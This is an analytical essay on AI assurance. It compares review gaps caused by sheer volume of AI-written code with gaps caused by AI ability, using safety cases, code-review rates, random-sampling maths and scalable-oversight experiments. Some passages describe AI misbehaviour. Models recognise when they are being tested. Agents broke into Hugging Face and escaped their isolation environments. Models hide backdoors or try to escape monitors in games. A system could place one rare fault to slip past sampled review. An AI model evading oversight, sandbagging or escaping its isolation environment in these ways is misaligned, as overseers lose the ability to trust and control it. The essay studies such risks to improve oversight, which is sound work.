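# Whether AI output too large to review is as hard to assure as output from a smarter system

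## What an assessor needs, and two ways to fall short

In engineering, assurance is justified confidence, open to challenge by others, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Makers of reactors, aircraft and warships have long had to provide it, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same demand. AI systems add a complication because they produce work that people build on, such as program code, experiments, proofs and reports. Someone has to vouch for that work before others rely on it. An assessor may fail because there is too much to read, or because they would not understand it however carefully they read. If these failures are equivalent, a very large amount of ordinary code is as hard to assure as a few pages from a system smarter than its assessors; otherwise, a remedy for one failure may be useless against the other.

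### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), a vocabulary that three standards bodies publish jointly, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. So nobody can say whether a system is assured until someone states what is supposed to be true of it, for what use and under what conditions. A developer who is certain of a claim but can't show grounds for it can't offer assurance.

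The usual way to set out the grounds is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It has four parts: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence behind those arguments. An objective can be quite exact. In the paper's sketch for an AI system, the developer must show that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Industries such as petrochemicals and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that complying with fixed design rules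 gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their own systems comprehensively.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), for example, covers the argument that an AI system is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. Its top claim is that the system cannot give cyberattackers any uplift. No single test could settle a claim that broad, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until one can be tested directly. One such claim is that the system scored no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a suite of tasks in finding software vulnerabilities. The evidence is the test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the score to the top claim, which is roughly that attackers need to find vulnerabilities, and a system no better at this than an apprentice adds little to what they can already do. A critic might object, for example, that the tasks don't resemble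 real targets or that the system held back during the test. The template calls such an objection a defeater.

The assessor judges whether the argument and its evidence hold. This is typically an independent third party, such as an auditor, who reviews the developer's case before a board or regulator decides on it, though Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator sometimes both assesses and decides. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish a valid argument, whose premises would guarantee its conclusion if they were true, from a sound one, which is valid and has true premises. An assessor can check validity from the document alone. Checking soundness requires examining the evidence itself, including the logs, the score sheets and the code that ran the tests, which gets harder as the quantity of evidence grows.

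Volume can also be a problem in the safety case itself. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, reproduced in its online ASEMS guidance *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". Safety cases have not always been comprehensible. In *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, Inge, Gardner and Brooking (2024) recall complaints about "impenetrable tomes". They adapt the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark to say that it is much harder to write a safety case so simple that it obviously has no faults than one so complicated that it has no obvious faults. People wrote those tomes by hand, so assurance had trouble with volume before any AI system contributed to it.

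Assessors need more confidence in some situations than in others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, each describing how confident the auditor is in the conclusions. The levels are modelled on other industries, where auditors give either "limited" or the stronger "reasonable" assurance. The level needed depends partly on what the audit costs and partly on how much harm a mistake would do. An assessor therefore aims for the level of confidence the situation requires, and can fall short of it.

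### The volume gap and the ability gap

Suppose an assessor is reviewing a single item of work, such as one change to a codebase. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that the assessor's verdict is right after *t* hours of study, and let *q* be the confidence the situation requires.

In a volume gap, *p*(*t*) rises towards certainty and passes *q* after a tolerable number of hours, *h*. The assessor could judge any one of the *N* items, but judging them all would take *N* × *h* hours, which is more than the review budget, the total checking effort available in the period. In an ability gap, *p*(*t*) rises but levels off below *q*, so more study does not bring the verdict up to standard, however long it lasts.

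Suppose an AI system has produced 10,000 items, each of which takes an hour to judge with near certainty, and the assessor has 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. The assessor can judge 2,000 items, which leaves an unread share (the fraction that no human has examined) of 80%. With five times the hours, the assessor could judge every item.

Now suppose there are only 100 items, and reviewers judge each one correctly 60% of the time however long they look. The same 2,000 hours allow 20 hours per item, so reviewers can read everything, but they still learn little about which items are faulty. If ten items are faulty, and reviewers are right 60% of the time about sound and faulty items alike, they will on average pass 54 sound items and 4 faulty ones, and reject the other 36 sound items. About 7% of the items they pass will be faulty, compared with 10% before review.

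These curves are simplified for illustration. Real ones differ from item to item and from person to person, training can raise a ceiling, and one pile of work may contain items of both sorts. The 60% case also counts as an ability gap only if reviewers tend to fail together, on the same items and for the same reasons. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among 101 of them would be right about 98% of the time. At an hour per review, the hundred items would then take 10,100 hours, almost exactly as many as the 10,000-item case, and the ability gap would have become a volume gap. We would expect reviewers to fail together when the work is beyond all of them, and rather less when each is merely careless.

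### Opacity at a time and opacity by nature

Philosophers of science have drawn a similar distinction for computer simulations, in which a machine carries out more calculations than its users can follow. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. An unopened file may stop being opaque once its recipient has had time to read it, but time does not remove essential opacity.

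Humphreys's own leading example shows that a volume gap, like an ability gap, can produce essential opacity and not just opacity at a time. He counts most simulations as essentially opaque because the computations are too fast and too complicated for any person or team to repeat or follow in practice. Much of the difficulty is quantity, since each addition is easy but there are too many to do. He dismisses the reply that people could do the sums in principle as a "philosophical fantasy". For a large enough run, he is right. A person working through a million billion operations at one a second would need some 32 million years. An assessor facing 10,000 hours of reading could realistically make up the time with five or six colleagues, but a volume gap that grows without limit eventually looks like a limit set by human nature.

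Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition does not settle what the relevant elements are. If we divide a simulation into a few large stages, a scientist can know how each came out, and the opacity disappears. If we divide it into single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Assurance has the same problem, because it is not settled what an assessor should count as an item. The same month of work might be one research contribution, four hundred code changes or a million lines, and the unread share depends on which of these the assessor counts.

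Beisbart's other objection concerns a reader with unlimited time. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still not grasp how the steps fit together, or be able to work out what would have followed if one had gone wrong. Beisbart counts a method as opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Susan has no such difficulty with any single step, but she may not understand the whole. Whether an assessor needs that understanding depends on the claim. Susan's checking is enough to vouch that each step follows the rules, but it may not be enough to vouch for how the system would behave in conditions nobody has run.

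An assessor with a volume gap can list the unread items in the report and ask for more people, more time or a slower flow of work, any of which would help. None of these would help with an ability gap, unless the new people had abilities the old ones lacked. The assessor would need some other source of evidence, or work in a form that people can judge. An ability gap is also easier to miss, because a record showing that reviewers examined every item makes the review look complete. In the 60% case, the reviewers wouldn't know that their ceiling was 60% unless someone tested them on items with known answers.

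### How much code AI now writes

The companies that build the most capable AI systems already produce large amounts of AI-written code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic also reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

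These are the companies' own counts, and people may have read much of the code that AI wrote. The eightfold rise bears more directly on review. If engineers had read every line in 2024, and had since kept the same reading pace and hours, they would now get through an eighth of the total. How reviewers have actually handled such a load has to be measured. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, takes the figures as a sign that the technology is helpful rather than "a great leap". He doubts that AI will soon build its own successors, but even if he is right, somebody still has to review the code.

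Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to threaten human oversight "long before" AI produces work beyond expert understanding. They support this forecast partly with testimony, such as that of Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Scalable oversight is the study of how people with limited time and skill can supervise AI. Bodkin and colleagues note that researchers in this field anticipated output beyond human comprehension, but say they know of no literature on extending *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output. How much that omission matters depends on whether volume and difficulty pose the same problem for oversight.

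There are four positions on that question. The first is that work nobody has read is as opaque to an assessor as work nobody could understand, because the assessor has no grounds for confidence in either. The second is that a developer can deal with volume by paying for more review or producing less, whereas no amount of money will let reviewers judge work that is beyond them. The third is that what matters is the effort needed to reach a stated confidence that one item is acceptable, compared with the effort needed to make it. On this view, hard work that is easy to check may be easier to assure than simple work that is hard to check. The fourth is that assurance never depended on reading everything, and that tests, controls on how the work is done and experience in use can support a safety case however much goes unread.

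## The view that unread work is as opaque as work beyond understanding

The equivalence view follows closely from the rule that the developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case. If the developer has no grounds for a claim, it hardly matters why the grounds are missing. In steps, the argument is:

1. A safety claim about a piece of work is only as good as the examination behind it.
2. Reading counts as examination only if it could have revealed a fault that mattered.
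3. So nobody has examined work that went unread, and nobody has examined work that reviewers read but could not judge.
4. Unexamined work supports no safety claim, whatever the reason it went unexamined.
5. An assessor is therefore in the same position in both cases.

A company might have AI agents maintain the code that trains its next model, including the code that switches on a monitor to record what the model does. One month the agents make 4,000 routine changes, and people have time to read only 800. The next month they make a single change, a new training method that no engineer can follow. Both times, the company wants to claim that the monitor still works. Its engineers can explain that they didn't have time to read most of the changes, or that they couldn't understand the new method, but neither explanation is a reason to believe the claim.

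On the curves for both gaps, the chance of a correct verdict is too low when the assessor has to sign. It is no better than a guess for an unopened file, and for an incomprehensible file it has levelled off below the confidence the situation requires. A regulator who needs an answer that day can't rely on either verdict.

### Whether volume comes first

Bodkin and colleagues hold something close to the first two premises. They call approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless", and apply this to a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A company could follow that rule without anyone understanding what they were approving. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. By the company's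 definition, a human still supervises this work and approves the output, but as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the human doesn't have to understand it.

To support their forecast that volume will be the first threat to oversight, they quote laboratory staff, whose statements describe rather different problems.

The clearest example comes from an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying that staff have "really no choice" but to ask another copy of Astra, the company's leading model, to read the first copy's output. He adds that people were still reading the code about one model generation ago. In an earlier prediction, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy" on understanding their own AI-generated code*, he expected developers to admit that they no longer fully understood the code they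 submitted. He also expected failures that would be harder to debug than usual but would eventually get fixed. If he is right that they would get fixed, people can still understand the code when they have to, so this is a volume gap.

In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, Daniel Selsam (2026) writes that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models drive. He was an early developer of Lean, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check, so he could presumably read most of the code he skips. But his main worry is that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour under test reveals little about how they would behave unconstrained. More reading would not solve that problem. Much of the statement is therefore about an ability gap, although the remark about raw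 code fits a volume gap.

Bodkin and colleagues also quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". In the original, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the employee contrasts those days with others when everything works and they feel superfluous. The employee doesn't mention reading code or having too much of it. Anthropic's own observation that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" is more relevant. A bottleneck implies that code is waiting for reviewers, which slows the company down. The equivalence view applies only if engineers let the code through without reading it, which avoids the delay but leaves the company without its grounds for confidence.

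Figures from OpenAI suggest that the amount of AI work to review is growing fast. Before June 2026, AI agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, so a researcher who did nothing but review would have about three workdays of agent activity to check each day. Running time is a poor measure of how much there is to read, since an agent may spend hours waiting for an experiment to finish, or write more in one hour than a person can read in a day.

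This makes it plausible that people at these companies already struggle to read the volume of AI output. Whether this happens "long before" AI surpasses expert understanding depends on when AI does so, which Bodkin and colleagues do not estimate. Even if the volume problem comes first, that would not make the two problems equivalent. They propose comprehension audits, in which contributors must explain their work without AI help, and this remedy assumes that people can understand the work if they spend enough time on it.

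### Volume as a superhuman capability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that volume is an ordinary problem and superior intelligence an extraordinary one, as the comparison so far has treated them. In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he distinguishes three forms of superhuman intellect. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

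Bostrom's example of speed superintelligence is a simulated human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. An examiner might understand every page, but if each thesis took a week to review, the examiner would be four theses behind by the end of the first working week. On Bostrom's account, then, a system can be superhuman without writing anything a person couldn't follow. A company running thousands of competent agents in parallel may be building something like what he calls collective superintelligence.

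He also argues that each form could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two, so whatever one could eventually bring about, the others could too (they would have the same "indirect reach"). This is the most worrying part of the account for an assessor, because agents no smarter than their supervisors may produce a smarter successor if they do enough AI research fast enough. A volume gap in AI research could therefore lead to an ability gap, which is a good reason to treat unread research code more seriously than, say, unread code for a shopping website.

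But equal indirect reach concerns what systems could eventually build, while an assessor has to judge what they have produced now. Bostrom doubts that the three forms of superintelligence have a definite order in what they can do directly, but he suggests that quality superintelligence is in some vague sense the most capable, because it could solve problems that are practically out of reach for the other two. He expects collective superintelligence to do best on tasks that can be split among many workers at once. Human reviewers could at least try to split up the checking of such work, which they could not do with an idea that none of them can grasp.

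Producing a lot of output also doesn't make a system superhuman, because Bostrom's definitions are based on performance. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) describes letting Astra organise its own team of agents over a weekend to build a modified version of the programming language Python. After 35 hours and about four billion tokens (the word fragments in which such models read and write), he had a lot of code and "absolutely nothing of value". This is one programmer's experiment, which he deliberately left to run without guidance, and other projects may go better. But it shows that a system can produce more than an assessor could read without being superhuman. The amount of code would still be a problem for the assessor if somebody used it.

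### Review that arrives too late

A reviewer who is able to judge a piece of work may still finish too late for the judgment to matter. If an AI agent's plan takes an hour to judge and the agent acts on it within five minutes, the reviewer is no better placed when the agent acts than someone who could never have judged the plan. Adding reviewers may not help, because twelve people usually can't do an hour of connected reasoning in five minutes.

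Reviews can also fall further and further behind when slightly more work arrives than reviewers can handle. If 50 code changes arrive each week and reviewers get through 40, the queue grows by ten a week. After 32 weeks, 320 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait eight weeks for review. If the agents typically rewrite a given piece of code every eight weeks, reviewers will from then on be judging code that is no longer in use.

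Something like this already happens in open-source software, where outsiders propose sets of changes known as pull requests. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) reports that one project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 of them open in February. He writes that in projects like it, many become too outdated to merge. The delay there wastes effort but does little damage, because the changes stay out of the software until someone accepts them.

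Work is more dangerous when it takes effect before anyone reviews it. Bodkin and colleagues note that a flaw in research code can pass into the model that the code trains. Removing it then requires retraining the model, which is expensive, and the flaw may be undetectable in the finished model. A reviewer could correctly identify the bug a month later, when the company already has a flawed model.

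In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and software, and OpenAI had to do some of its reviewing afterward. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that OpenAI traced the attack to its own models after Hugging Face had detected, contained and disclosed it. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) describes later investigations, which found that more than a thousand agents had escaped the environments meant to isolate them over several months. Investigators reconstructed much of what the agents had done, so the events were not beyond human understanding. It is less clear whether the volume of work caused OpenAI's delay, since a company can also miss an intrusion because nobody is looking in the right place.

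When review would come too late, making the system wait usually solves the problem. If an agent may not act until a person has approved its plan, the person can review it in time. Waiting does not help if the reviewer will understand the plan no better tomorrow. But some work, such as defending a computer network during an attack, is pointless if delayed. The deadline then limits review as firmly as the reviewer's ability does, and the equivalence view is very nearly right.

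### Equal ignorance, unequal remedies and risks

The argument does show that an assessor knows as little about a particular unread change as about one they read but couldn't understand, and should vouch for neither. But it is less convincing about a whole body of work. An assessor with 4,000 routine changes can choose which to open and will learn something from each, but would learn very little from rereading a change they can't understand.

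For the same reason, even if we know equally little about unread work and work beyond our understanding, the two may need different remedies. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) models review as a limit on throughput: reviewers can keep up only while the number of items, multiplied by the time each needs, stays within the hours available. If that load grows by a fixed percentage each year while review capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load must eventually exceed capacity. With load growing at 30% a year and capacity otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. A one-off, permanent cut of 95% in the load postpones it by 11.4 years.

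This result supports the equivalence view, because it implies that hiring alone will not keep up with compounding output. But Naito also shows that limiting the number of submissions works much better, since it slows the growth, and stops it if the time per item stays constant. He describes the model as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it concerns institutions such as patent offices, which anyone may send work to. An AI company decides how many agents to run. Competition may make it reluctant to run fewer, but doing so could reduce its routine changes to a number its reviewers can handle. Running fewer agents would not help them review a training method that nobody understands.

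The risks can also differ, and sometimes volume is worse. In Naito's model, the number of undetected errors is the number of items multiplied by the error rate and by the share of errors that reviewers miss. In the earlier examples, reviewers have time for only 2,000 of 10,000 easy items, and they judge 100 hard items correctly 60% of the time. If a tenth of the items are faulty in each case, a company that releases all the unread easy items lets through about 800 faults, while reviewers wrongly pass about 4 faulty hard items.

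Counting faults ignores how much harm each one does and whether anyone can fix it. Once a fault in unread code has caused an accident, engineers can find and recognise it, but if the work is beyond their understanding, they may be unable to identify the cause even afterwards. It also matters whether the system is trying to hide something. To slip a fault past reviewers who only lack time, it would have to predict which changes they won't read, whereas it could leave a fault they can't recognise in changes they do read.

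These differences may shrink if a volume gap stays open for long. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly more efficient on average. The experiments tested people learning something new, so the effect on experienced engineers over several years may be smaller. But if engineers lose these skills through lack of practice, they will take longer to judge each unread file, and eventually they will be unable to understand some of the files.

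## The view that volume is a cost and can be paid for

The cost view holds that more reviewers, more time or less output can narrow the gap when there is too much AI output to review, but not when the system is smarter than its reviewers. On this view, reviewing the output is a production cost like any other, and a developer who leaves work unread has chosen not to pay it.

Rost (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, where he asks whether a superintelligent system could legitimately govern people. He separates reasoning that people can't access because they lack the tools to interpret it from reasoning they couldn't follow even with full access. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to follow, but Rost argues that a diligent enough reader can do it because judge and reader share a "cognitive architecture", meaning roughly that their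 minds work in the same way. Diligence would not help if a system relied on mental operations that people cannot perform.

A large body of routine code is much like the opinion, since anyone who knows the programming language can read each file. The comparison gets weaker as the amount of code grows. One person can read 200 pages and remember the argument, but a million pages would take a team. Each member would know only a part, so the team might miss faults in how the parts interact. Still, each member would be doing work that people can do.

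### The price of reading everything

If reviewers can judge items separately, they can work in parallel, and ten of them will finish in about a tenth of the time one would need. In that case, we can estimate how much it would cost to have enough reviewers to check all the output.

Suppose the AI's output is 500,000 lines of code. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers had reviewed their own work, and found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate. A ten-month study at the networking company Cisco covered 2,500 reviews. The firm that sold Cisco its review software describes the results in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, and concludes that nobody should review code much faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. At 200 to 400 lines an hour, 500,000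 lines take 1,250 to 2,500 hours, or about 31 to 63 forty-hour weeks. If reviewers are paid $100 an hour, the review costs $125,000 to $250,000.

Few people can read code attentively for forty hours a week. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, recommends at most two two-hour sessions a day, because inspection teams find fewer errors when they work longer. At twenty hours a week, one reader would need 63 to 125 weeks, and ten readers would need 6 to 13.

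Fagan's own inspections at IBM were also far more thorough. Four people each studied the code at 125 lines an hour, then went through it together at 150. That took about 59 person-hours per thousand lines, which would be 29,000 for the whole pile. He calls these rates conservative and says they apply to systems programming, the code that computers themselves run on. Teams inspecting business applications went four to six times faster.

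Reviewers find more errors when they spend more time on the same code. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports a 1991 study by Russell in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when they read 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. Multiplying each rate by its speed gives roughly six errors an hour at all three speeds. If that held for our 500,000 lines, reading five times as fast would save four-fifths of the hours but miss nearly four-fifths of the errors that slow reading would have found. These are only three measurements, and some of the difference may come from the code itself, but they suggest that a company can't make finding the same errors much cheaper by telling its reviewers to hurry.

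Even slow reading misses many defects. The developers that Kemerer and Paulk studied found more than half of the defects in their code when they read at the recommended rate. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on errors in financial spreadsheets, estimates from older studies of programming that several rounds of inspection find about 90%. So a company can pay for second and third readings to gain more confidence, but each reading adds less than the one before.

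### When output outgrows the reviewers

The Star's *The Big Bang* (2026), a New York Times report, describes a financial company whose output rose from 25,000 to 250,000 lines of code a month after it adopted an AI coding tool. It soon had a million lines waiting for review. If each reviewer reads 200 to 400 lines an hour for twenty hours a week, the company would need about 7 to 14 full-time reviewers to keep up with new code. Another ten could clear the backlog in three to six months. A financial company could probably afford this.

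Finding the reviewers may be harder than paying them. Joe Sullivan, who advises a venture capital firm, told the newspaper that there are not enough application security engineers "on the planet" to meet the needs of American companies alone. He said the large companies he works with would add five to ten more if they could. Companies can train people for this work, but training them takes longer than a month.

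Growth is a more serious problem. Output that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years. The financial company would then need about 460 to 920 reviewers, and eight times that number a year later. Anthropic reports a much slower rise in the code its typical engineer merges, eightfold in about two years. Even that rate would turn 7 to 14 reviewers into roughly 58 to 115. In Naito's model, if output doubles every four months, doubling the number of reviewers gains only four months. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that computing power can expand the supply of AI labour without bound, while human oversight has no such source of growth, so the share of the work that people can verify falls towards zero.

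This argument assumes that the company lets its output grow. Naito excludes hospitals from his model because, when a fixed medical staff uses AI for diagnosis, the hospital controls the caseload, and hiring may keep pace with it. Some software companies have also given up some output to keep their code reviewed. Steve Ruiz, the founder of the digital whiteboard company Tldraw, stopped taking code from outsiders in January 2026, after a flood of contributions that he believed came from AI bots. Sachin Kamdar of the start-up Elvex requires a human to review all of the company's code, because otherwise "they're not going to know why it broke".

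### Reading a random sample

An assessor who can't read everything can still learn a good deal by reading a random sample. Suppose *k* faults are scattered across the output, and the assessor reads a fraction *f* of the items. Each fault has a chance of 1 − *f* of falling outside the sample. The chance that the sample misses every fault is (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

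| Share read | 1 fault | 10 faults | 60 faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An assessor could read a 5% sample of the 500,000 lines in only 63 to 125 hours. If the code had 60 faults, the assessor would find about three on average and miss the other 57. But the assessor could estimate from those three that the code has about 60 faults in all, and refuse to approve the work until someone has corrected it.

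Sampling also weakens the argument that oversight must fail once people can read only a tiny share of the output. How accurately a random sample measures the fault rate depends almost entirely on the number of items sampled, not the total number. If an assessor reads 3,000 randomly chosen items and finds no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one item in 1,000 is faulty, whether there are 100,000 items or ten million. Reading the same number of items therefore supports the same claim about the rate as output grows, but not about the total number of faults, since 64 times as much code with the same fault rate contains 64 times as many faults.

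This assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only a share *d*, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*k*. With *d* at one half, reviewers who read a 5% sample find at least one of 60 faults 78% of the time instead of 95%.

The cost view therefore works well for common accidental faults. An AI system that makes a mistake about how a piece of software works will probably repeat it in many places, and a modest sample will probably include one of them. But if a fault occurs only once, a 5% sample will miss it 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the assessor must read 95% of the work and recognise the fault on sight.

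A deliberately placed fault is likely to be of this rare kind, because a system trying to cause harm would have no reason to place sixty faults if one were enough. Random selection prevents the system from predicting which items will escape review, provided that the assessor draws the sample after the work is finished. It also makes repeated attempts risky, because a system that tried sixty times against a 5% sample would have a 95% chance of being caught at least once. But this offers little protection if a single success is enough to cause a disaster. A deliberate fault can also look innocent, which lowers *d*.

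The assessor can respond by reading all of the code in which a fault could do serious harm, such as the code that switches on a monitor, and sampling the rest. The Star reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, is building a product to help engineers prioritize the most sensitive code. Prioritizing gives the assessor more assurance from a limited amount of reading, but only if the assessor knows which code is dangerous.

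### What money buys against an ability gap

The formula also shows why ability gaps are a different problem from volume on the cost view. More hours raise *f*, the share that people read. But if *d* is close to zero because the reviewers would not recognize a fault, they could read every line and still find almost nothing. More spending would then help only if it could raise *d*.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones. They set up four games between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it:

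- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two opposing debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious change in a program that must still pass its original tests, and the Guard tries to spot it.
- In Wargames, an AI system at an imaginary company tries to escape, and a monitor tries to stop it.

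The researchers played many models against each other and gave each one two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. In the Elo system, which is also used in chess, a player who trails by 400 points can expect to win about one game in eleven. The researchers fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. From these lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and the rates fell further for stronger systems. A judge who tossed a coin would get 50% in Debate, so even the best result is close to chance. These estimates already allow for a chain of intermediate overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model, with the number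 of links chosen to give the best odds.

Volume can't explain these failures, because a Guard in Backdoor Code had only one program to inspect. But the experiment is weaker evidence for an ability gap than it appears from the percentages. Stronger Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker Houdinis. The models were also playing assigned roles, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simplified. They did not test whether a Guard would do better with more time, which is the most important question for the cost view.

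Later experiments come closer to testing what extra spending achieves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge the solutions of all 15. The judges rejected fewer of the wrong solutions when stronger models had produced them. A better judge usually helped, but when the solutions came from a strong model, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was little more useful than a small model with seven billion parameters. All of these models are now well behind the best. They also weren't trying to hide their mistakes, and a system that was might be harder to judge.

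*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the cost view. Weaker models judged whether a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems were correct, with or without a second model acting as a critic. The critic improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairings. In one of those three, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the problems by itself, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5%. So a judge with the right help can sometimes assess work that it could not have produced.

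The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and extra rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In these experiments, a more able critic helped, as long as the judge checked what it said.

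*FormalJudge* (2026) reports a similar pattern in deception detection. AI judges became less accurate as the agents they judged grew larger, but accuracy stayed above 90% when the judge only extracted simple facts and a logic solver did the reasoning.

Money may therefore close some ability gaps. A company whose reviewers can't follow a new training method may be able to hire someone who can, or pay for research that makes the method easier to check. It can't close the gap by buying more hours from the same kind of reviewer. If the work is beyond everyone the company could hire, and nobody has found another way to check it, the company has nothing to buy that would close the gap.

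### A gap that nobody will pay to close

Defenders of the equivalence view can reply that a gap nobody will pay to close lasts just as long as one that nobody can close. Rost's account of COMPAS supports them. Some American courts have used this program in sentencing to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is a simple statistical model that people could understand, but its developer claimed the details were a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using it, with mandatory warnings about its opacity and limitations. According to Rost, the court could not compel the developer to disclose how it worked. The obstacle was secrecy rather than the cost of reading, but the gap still stayed open even though people could have closed it.

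The objection is right for an assessor who must sign today, but it is less persuasive about what should happen next. A regulator can order a company to read all the code that controls its monitors before running that code. The company can estimate the cost and comply, and if it refuses, the regulator knows whom to blame. An order to understand a method that nobody can understand would be useless, so the regulator would have to forbid the method or ask for another kind of evidence.

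How much this difference matters in practice depends on how many reviewers the company would have to hire. The financial company needs 7 to 14, so it can close its gap whenever it is willing to hire them. If it needed 920, there might not be enough qualified people to hire at any salary, in which case it could close the gap only by accepting less code.

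## The view that the cost of checking draws the line

The third view is that the amount of work and the intelligence behind it matter only because they affect how long checking takes. Suppose there are *N* items, and an assessor needs *c* hours to be confident enough that each is acceptable. The assessor can vouch for them all as long as *N* × *c* is no more than the hours available for review. Production cost matters mainly because people tend to make more of whatever is cheap to make, which raises *N*.

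This puts both gaps on one scale. In a volume gap, *c* is tolerable but *N* is too large. In an ability gap, *c* is infinite, so even one item exceeds the budget. Some work falls in between. If each of 20 research papers takes a month to judge, one assessor will need 20 months, even though there are few papers and the assessor is able to judge all of them.

### How much of the output gets checked

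When the work exceeds the budget, some of it goes unchecked. The economist Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share that gets checked:

φ = min{1, *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κ* × *G*)}

Here *G* is the number of items, *κ* is the human effort needed to check each one, and *V* is the human effort available. The share of checking that can keep pace with any number of items, such as running automated tests, is *m*. The formula caps the result at 1 because checking cannot cover more than all the items.

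In Gan's illustration, machines do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% of the items are checked (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If the number of items doubles, people can cover only a quarter of their part, and the checked share falls to 40%. A second doubling lowers it to 30%. The share never falls below the 20% that machines check, and if machines could do all the checking, it would stay at 100% however many items there were.

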